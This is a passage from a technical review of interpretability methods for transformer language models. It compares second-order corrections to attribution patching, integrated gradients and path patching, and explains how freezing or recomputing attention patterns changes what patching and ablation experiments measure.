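where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path of the patch, the remainder $\Phi$ is no larger than $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Halving the patch would then divide the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

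The Hessian is too large to write out, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating the gradient's dot product with $\delta$ gives $H\delta$. In the researchers' timings, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one. This multiplies the cost by $K$ and divides the bound on the remainder by $K^2$. The saturated weight from the start of this section shows why several steps may be necessary:

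| Method | Predicted fall in the weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.050 |
| Gradient with one second-order correction | 0.171 |
| Five corrected steps | 0.594 |
| Average gradient over ten steps | 0.590 |
| Recomputed softmax | 0.590 (exact) |

A single correction recovers less than a third of the true change, because the second derivative at a weight of 0.99 is almost as uninformative as the first. Five steps are enough, but recomputing the softmax is exact and takes much less compute.

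#### Results on real models

Zhang and Wang patched whole attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is indirect object identification, and the fact task is factual completion.

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
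|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | | 89.5 |

The correction usually reduces the error, sometimes by a lot. On Pythia-410M, however, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Using several steps fixes this. The gains look larger for typical heads than for the most important ones. On Gemma-2-2B, one correction reduced the median error over all heads from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the error for the five most important heads on the fact task fell only from 51.7% to 43.2%.

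Such errors can make an important head in a circuit look minor. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest effect on the name task. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

GIM did worse than the plain gradient in every row of the table. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, with 20 prompts and a different error measure, GIM's error for attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for the plain gradient. I don't think the table refutes GIM, because the benchmark is the effect of patching one head at a time, and GIM departs from that quantity by design. Zhang and Wang make a similar point.

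They also use the size of the quadratic term relative to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, flagging components where this ratio exceeds 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. This test could also miss a severely saturated head, since both the first and second derivatives shrink there. In the example with a weight of 0.99, the ratio is about 2.5, so the head would be flagged, but the recommended correction would still be much too small.

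### Does downstream curvature undermine the QK fix?

Zhang and Wang argue that the dominant error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they use only local curvature. Their main evidence is about MLP neurons. The second derivative of the model's output with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's second derivative as a correction produced errors above 750%.

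The QK fix does not approximate the softmax with a first or second derivative, so it is unaffected by how poorly such a derivative would predict the change.

The comparison is also weak evidence about neurons. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $y = f(z)$ its activation and $M$ the output measure. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dy}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2 .$$

The local part of the curvature is $f''(z)$ times $dM/dy$, and $dM/dy$ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The paper tests the correction $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, which omits $dM/dy$. This correction could therefore correlate poorly with the total curvature, and be very inaccurate, even if the activation function caused all of the error.

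The paper's measurements suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neuron inputs. Replacing a neuron's input has exactly the same effect on the model as replacing its activation with the corresponding value, so any difference between the two estimates comes from the activation function. The median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for activations in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Computing the activation exactly and using the gradient from there onward, as the QK fix does for attention, would therefore remove most of the error. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function for this reason.

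The experiments on attention heads don't test the QK fix either. Zhang and Wang patch each head's output, which comes after that head's softmax. The original QK fix applies to queries and keys, so it would leave the estimate for a head's output unchanged. Zhang and Wang do report that AtP\* lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they used their own reimplementation of AtP\*, which they describe as linearizing the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the original recomputes the softmax exactly.

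Part of the argument also applies to the QK fix, which assumes that everything after the patched head's weights responds linearly. It therefore ignores the curvature of later layers, including the softmaxes of later heads. If a patch moves 0.59 of a head's weight, the head's output can change enough for that curvature to matter. In principle, the two methods could be combined by recomputing the softmax first and then applying a second-order correction to the resulting change in the head's output. Finding out whether this is worth the extra computation would require comparing the methods on patched queries and keys in saturated heads, which neither paper does.

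### Integrated gradients as an estimate of patching

Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along the path from $n$ to $n'$:

$$(n'-n)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\big(n + t\,(n'-n)\big)\,dt .$$

If only one component moves along the path, the integral of the gradient along that path equals the true patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass.

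Zhang and Wang found integrated gradients about as accurate as their own method of corrected steps when each used ten backward passes per head, which allows ten steps of integrated gradients or five corrected steps. The two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the corrected steps did slightly better on the other two. On Pythia-410M's name task, the corrected steps did slightly better than integrated gradients with 35 steps (18.0% versus 18.5%).

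Both methods stay near 41% error on Gemma-2-2B's fact task, even though their error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M's name task, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 didn't reduce the error of integrated gradients. Curvature probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error. The estimates and the measured effects may also differ in some other way, such as numerical precision.

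Running integrated gradients on one head at a time is useful for checking the theory, but it takes more compute than exact patching. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate this at about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Patching all 1,024 heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes.

A second-order correction has the same problem if it needs separate passes for each head. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that covers all components with one Hessian-vector product, but as described, it doesn't compute quite the quantity in their error formula. Component $i$'s share of that product is $\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other patched component, while the correction for an isolated patch is only $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$.

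Integrated gradients can also move all components together, which takes the same number of passes however many components there are. Most circuit-finding work uses this version. It is not guaranteed to match isolated patches, because the gradient for one component depends on how far the others have moved. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Zhang and Wang's multi-step method produced more faithful circuits than this version in five of six settings. The exception was the name task with Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients was clearly better, with a score of 3.29 against 2.15.

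### Learning from a few exact patches

A researcher can also use a small number of exact patches to estimate the errors in the gradient estimates for other components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a representative sample of components on a single prompt, take the median error of their estimates, and add it to the estimates for all the components they didn't patch. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

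The median corrects an error that most components share but does little for a component with an unusually large error. If the sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.60, every unmeasured estimate moves by −0.03. An unmeasured component with an error of −0.60 would still be off by 0.57. Saturation can easily produce such large errors because it affects some queries and keys severely and others hardly at all.

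When many prompts come from the same task, Zhang and colleagues instead learn a separate correction for each component from a few prompts where they have measured its effect. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors recurred from prompt to prompt. If a head is saturated in the same way on every prompt of a task, the errors for its queries and keys should also recur, so this method could learn to correct them, but the experiments cover only whole heads and neurons.

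## Freezing or recomputing attention in patching and ablation experiments

Gradient methods try to estimate the result of an exact patch, but that result depends on how much of the model the researcher allows to change in response. If later heads recompute their attention patterns, the experiment measures the patch's full effect. If the researcher freezes those patterns, it measures only the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the patterns changing. Published experiments use both settings, which can give very different results.

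### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $Y(x, A)$ be the model's output when a patched site has the activation $x$ and the heads after it use the attention patterns $A$. Without intervention, the model computes the patterns $A(x)$. A patch changes $x$ to $x'$, and three effects follow:

$$\text{Total} = Y(x', A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$$
$$\text{Direct} = Y(x', A(x)) - Y(x, A(x))$$
$$\text{Indirect} = Y(x, A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$$

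Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect, while patching with frozen attention patterns measures the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, researchers record the patterns from the patched run and impose them on an unpatched run, a step called replaying.

It is tempting to subtract the direct effect from the total effect and call the rest "the effect of attention". The difference is

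$$Y(x', A(x')) - Y(x', A(x)) ,$$

which is the effect of changing the patterns after the content has already changed. Replaying the patterns changes them while the content is still the original. The two agree only if content and attention don't interact. In the earlier example where a patch changed the third token's value and score together, subtraction gives +0.089 and replaying gives −0.575.

The disagreement can be total. In each row of this table, the patch has a total effect of 1:

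| How content and attention combine | Patterns frozen | Attention's share by subtraction | Attention's share by replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both changes are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either change is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row describes a head that starts attending to a token just as the token gains a useful value. The third row could arise if a later MLP unit reaches its maximum output when it gets either signal. In that case, someone who only froze the patterns would conclude that attention plays no part, even though the new patterns alone can produce the whole effect.

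*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) patches attention outputs from a persuasive prompt into an anonymized one, one layer at a time, at the tokens of the listed answer options. It then either replays the resulting patterns of selected later heads in a run without the patch, or repeats the patch with those heads' patterns frozen. It also runs both experiments with patches in the opposite direction. The paper concludes that the patterns of a group it calls decision heads mediate a substantial portion of the upstream patch's effect, while those of a group of auxiliary heads generally account for less by themselves.

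Together, the two experiments give better evidence than either alone, because an interaction that inflates one estimate can deflate the other. However, when only selected heads are frozen, the attention patterns of all the other heads can still change, and any remaining effect may pass through them.

### Patching one part of a head

A researcher can also patch the separate parts of a head. Suppose that each score in the running example is the product of a query and a key that are single numbers. The query is 1 and the keys are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the usual scores. A second input has a query of 2, keys of 0, 1 and 1, and values of 2, 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when different parts of the head come from the second input:

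| Part from the second input | Weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.575 | |
| Values | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.421 | +0.845 |
| Query | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.851 | +0.276 |
| Keys | 0.155, 0.422, 0.422 | −0.267 | −0.842 |
| Whole pattern | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | −0.405 | −0.980 |
| Head's output | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | 0.595 | +0.020 |

Patching the head's output changes almost nothing, even though the head attends to different tokens and moves different values on the two inputs. A small effect from an output patch therefore doesn't show that the head does the same thing on both inputs.

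The effects of the query and the keys don't add up to the effect of the pattern either. The new query raises the output by 0.276 with the original keys but lowers it by 0.138 with the new keys.

If the researcher freezes an attention head's pattern, patching the queries or keys has no effect, because they act only through the pattern. This zero effect follows from the setup, so it is not evidence about the model. Patching the residual stream before the head changes the queries, keys and values, but with the pattern frozen, only the change in the values affects the head's output.

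Patching only the values helps show what a heavily attended token contributes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) replaces an attention sink's value while keeping the whole attention pattern fixed. As a control, it gives the sink a value from a token that isn't a sink. This separates the effect of attending strongly to a position from the effect of the information there.

These patches are easy to get wrong in code. A simple test is to patch a layer with its own activations, which should leave the output unchanged. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that this changed its model's output by exactly 0, and also checks that every row of attention weights sums to 1. Patching a layer with its own activations would not catch an experiment that freezes patterns by mistake, because the frozen and recomputed patterns are the same on the recorded input.

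### Path patching

Patching a head's output measures its effect through every later component. To find out which later component matters, Wang and colleagues used path patching in their 2022 study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to know how one head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver), such as another head's query:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the outputs of all heads. In their experiments, the second prompt had three unrelated names, so it gave no clue about which name to predict.
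2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold every other head's output at its original value, but let the MLP layers respond. Record the receiver's new query.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded one. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logits.

In step 2, holding the other heads fixed prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. In step 3, the receiver has to recompute its pattern, because a new query can change the head's output only through the pattern. If the receiver is the final logits instead of a head, step 3 is unnecessary because step 2 already gives the result.

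Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the receiver and found "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden the effect these four heads have through the queries.

Path patching holds the other heads' outputs fixed, which is stricter than freezing their patterns. A head with a frozen pattern still moves any new content that reaches its sources. Suppose removing an early head has three consequences:

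- The logit of the answer loses 1.0 that the head had contributed through the residual stream.
- A later head attends to a source token with a weight of 0.6, and the source's value falls from 2.5 to 2.0.
- The later head's weight on that source falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

If the later head's other sources have values of 0, the original logit is $1.0 + 0.6 \times 2.5 = 2.5$. The measured effect of the removal depends on what the later head may do:

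| Later head | New logit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output held fixed | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Pattern frozen, values respond | 1.2 | −1.3 |
| Pattern recomputed | 0.4 | −2.1 |

Researchers use "direct effect" for both −1.0 and −1.3. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, a feature's direct effect on a logit can pass through the OV sides of attention heads as well as the residual stream. The paper notes that these values are exact but omit the feature's effect on attention patterns. A direct effect from path patching to the logits would exclude the route through other heads, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

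### Removing an attention link

To test whether a destination needs to attend to a particular source, a researcher can remove the link between them before or after the softmax.

To remove it before the softmax, the researcher sets the score to minus infinity, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. The other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. To remove it after the softmax, the researcher sets the attention weight to zero and leaves the other weights alone, so the total falls below 1. If the head's output is $o$, the results are

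$$\text{before: } \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j}, \qquad \text{after: } o - a_j v_j .$$

The expression on the left is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. In the running example, where the original output is 0.575, the two removals give:

| Link removed | Weights after masking the score | Output | Weights after zeroing the weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | −0.269 | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.090 |
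| Second token | 0.881, 0, 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.665, 0, 0.090 | 0.575 |
| Third token | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 0.731 | 0.665, 0.245, 0 | 0.665 |

The difference is clearest for the second token. Its value is zero, so zeroing its weight doesn't change the output, but masking its score raises the output by 0.186 because most of the freed weight goes to the first token.

Zeroing the weight removes exactly the contribution that a frozen-pattern analysis assigns to the source, $a_j v_j$, so it is the right way to check such an analysis. Masking the score shows what the head would do if that source were unavailable. The masked head's weights still sum to one, which makes the result easier to interpret as a change in attention. After zeroing, the remaining weights sum to less than one, which an ordinary softmax does not allow, and later layers may respond in unusual ways.

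The choice between zeroing a weight and masking its score is especially important for attention sinks. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, zeroing the weight leaves the output unchanged, but masking the score multiplies the output by ten. The tenfold increase mostly shows that the sink was absorbing weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* removes sinks by setting their weight to zero and then dividing the remaining weights by their sum. This is equivalent to masking the score, even though the edit happens after the softmax.

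Blocking a link in one head rarely shows whether information needs to move between two tokens, because other heads can move it instead. *Deneb-Vritra* therefore masks the chosen links in every head across a window of layers, selecting them by the roles of the two tokens, for example from one answer option to the others. Even when the links from A to B are blocked, one head may move information from A to a third token C, and a later head may move it from C to B. A small effect therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the direct links.

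### When later heads compensate

A total effect can be small because later components compensate for the change. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names fell by only about 5%, because other heads began to copy the correct name. They identified eight of these backup name movers. The ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter, although they normally do much of the copying.

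McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. They ablated individual attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts and compared the resulting change in the answer's logit with each layer's direct contribution to that logit. The change was often much smaller, because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so compensation can develop even when no parts are switched off in training.

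A layer's contribution can change through its values as well as its attention patterns, so the experiments on whole layers don't establish that later heads changed where they attended. The role of attention is clearer in *Copy Suppression* (2023), where McDougall and colleagues studied a single head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. They estimate that this behavior accounts for 76.9% of what the head does.

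Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of the correct name. The suppressing head then attends less to that name and suppresses it less, which restores part of the lost logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to copy suppression.

Suppose, for example, that the name movers add 3 to the correct name's logit, and the suppressing head attends to that name with a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 1. Ablating the name movers lowers that weight to 0.1, so the suppressing head subtracts only 0.2 and the logit falls by 2.2 in total. If the suppressing head's pattern were frozen, the head would still subtract 1, and the logit would fall by the full 3.

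A frozen-pattern effect can therefore be smaller or larger than the total effect. It was smaller in the path-patching example (1.3 compared with 2.1) because the change in attention added to the damage, and it is larger here because the change in attention offsets some of the damage.

Freezing the patterns also doesn't prevent every form of compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text rather than a narrow task. They found that self-repair varied widely between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss. Changes in the final normalization denominator could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, and small sets of MLP neurons also contributed to the repair. An experiment that freezes attention but recomputes the normalization and MLPs still includes their compensation.

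#### Compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues give the most direct comparison of frozen and recomputed attention in a large model, in a footnote. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they had to edit many heads' keys before the model stopped predicting "Sally". When they froze the patterns of the heads they weren't editing, editing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

The number of heads edited gives a rough estimate of how much the other heads compensate. Suppose each edited head removes the same amount of support for "Sally" and the other heads restore a share $c$ of it. When the other heads are free to respond, each edit has $1-c$ times the effect it has when they are frozen, so the researchers need $1/(1-c)$ times as many edits. If freezing more than halves the number of edits needed, $c$ must be above one half.

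This estimate is probably too high. The heads with the largest loadings matter most, and if the researchers edited those first, each additional head removed less than the ones before it. Compensation could then account for a smaller share and still require editing more than twice as many heads.

The comparison supports the researchers' suspicion that other heads compensate by changing where they attend. It doesn't show which heads respond, or whether they attend more to "Sally" or less to tokens that favor other answers.

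### Frozen attention in the validation of attribution graphs

When Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model, they held attention patterns fixed at their values from the unperturbed run. The graph's edges are conditional on those patterns, so this tests the edges under the condition they assume. If attention could change, a failed prediction might mean that an edge was wrong, or only that the intervention had changed attention, which the graph doesn't cover.

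The drawback is that both the graph and the test leave out a feature's effects on attention patterns. If a feature acts only by directing attention, the graph gives it no influence, and changing it with frozen patterns has no effect. The test therefore agrees with the graph even if the feature is important. The features that mark the correct option in the multiple-choice example act largely by directing attention.

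#### What the interventions hold fixed besides attention

The researchers' features can write to many layers, so they also have to decide how the MLP layers respond. In constrained patching, they change a feature's contribution over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed beforehand, so only later layers can respond. In iterative patching, they also recompute the features within the range, which captures more of the change's effects but lets errors build up through repeated encoding and decoding.

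With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test. It is certain to pass if the constrained range ends at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream, because the source feature then affects the target through the same fixed linear function that defines the edge.

The researchers found a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured influence when they held the MLP outputs fixed over a short range starting at each feature's own layer. They note that initially inactive components might dampen a perturbation, which would lower the agreement. With attention frozen, later heads can't contribute to that dampening by attending elsewhere.

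#### Strong interventions make the choice more important

Researchers often have to push features well beyond zero to change a model's answer. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, reversing the sign of a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter of "DAG" had only a minor effect on the answer. Setting the feature to −5 times its original activation had a visible effect.

Suppose a feature adds 1 to an attention score, and the attended token has a weight of 0.6. Setting the feature to zero lowers the score by 1 and the weight to 0.36. Setting it to −4 times its original value lowers the score by 5 and the weight to 0.01. Freezing the pattern would keep the weight at 0.6 in both cases, so the frozen experiment resembles what the model would do by itself less and less as the intervention gets stronger.

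#### The settings in open tools

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for building and testing attribution graphs. The library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a direct-effects mode. Its code has a separate `freeze_attention` setting for interventions, so a user can make the same change to a feature once with attention patterns frozen and once with them recomputed.

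One of their demonstrations uses the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", to which Gemma-2-2B assigns "Austin" a probability of 0.441. In a constrained intervention on layers 16 to 21, they set the Texas features to −4 times their original activations and the California features to 10 times theirs. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.303, so the state features influence the answer. Comparing the results with attention frozen and with attention recomputed would show how much of that influence depends on changes in the attention patterns.

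Freezing is less practical when the model generates text, because a pattern recorded on the prompt has no rows for the new tokens. The model has to compute their attention as it goes. Hanna and colleagues also suppressed features for Spanish while Gemma continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the continuation switched to English. The outcome of such an experiment includes any changes in attention at the new tokens.

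Interventions on queries and keys test how features influence attention patterns, which Ameisen and colleagues' interventions exclude by freezing the patterns. Kamath and colleagues flipped Haiku's answer about the color of a banana by changing features only where selected heads compute their queries, so the edit could act only through those heads' patterns. This doesn't replace interventions with frozen patterns, because it leaves out what the same features contribute through the values.

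### Matching the experiment to the question

| Question | Procedure | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a component matter in the working model? | Patch or ablate it and recompute everything after it | A total effect, including any compensation |
| What does it do if attention can't respond? | Apply the same patch with all patterns frozen | An effect through content at the recorded attention weights |
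| What does the change in attention do by itself? | Replay the patched run's patterns in an unpatched run | An effect of the new patterns on the original content |
| Does a feature direct a particular head's attention? | Edit it only in that head's queries or keys, and recompute the pattern | An influence on where the head attends, and on the output through that head |
| Does one head act on another without going through other heads? | Path patching, with the other heads' outputs held fixed up to the receiver | An effect along that route, including the MLP layers on it |
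| What does a source contribute at its recorded weight? | Zero the attention weight after the softmax | The source's contribution in a frozen-pattern analysis |
| What would a head do without a source? | Mask the score before the softmax | The effect of losing the source and redistributing its weight |
| Do other heads compensate by changing their attention? | Repeat an ablation with and without freezing the other heads' patterns | How far changes in those patterns offset or add to the ablation |
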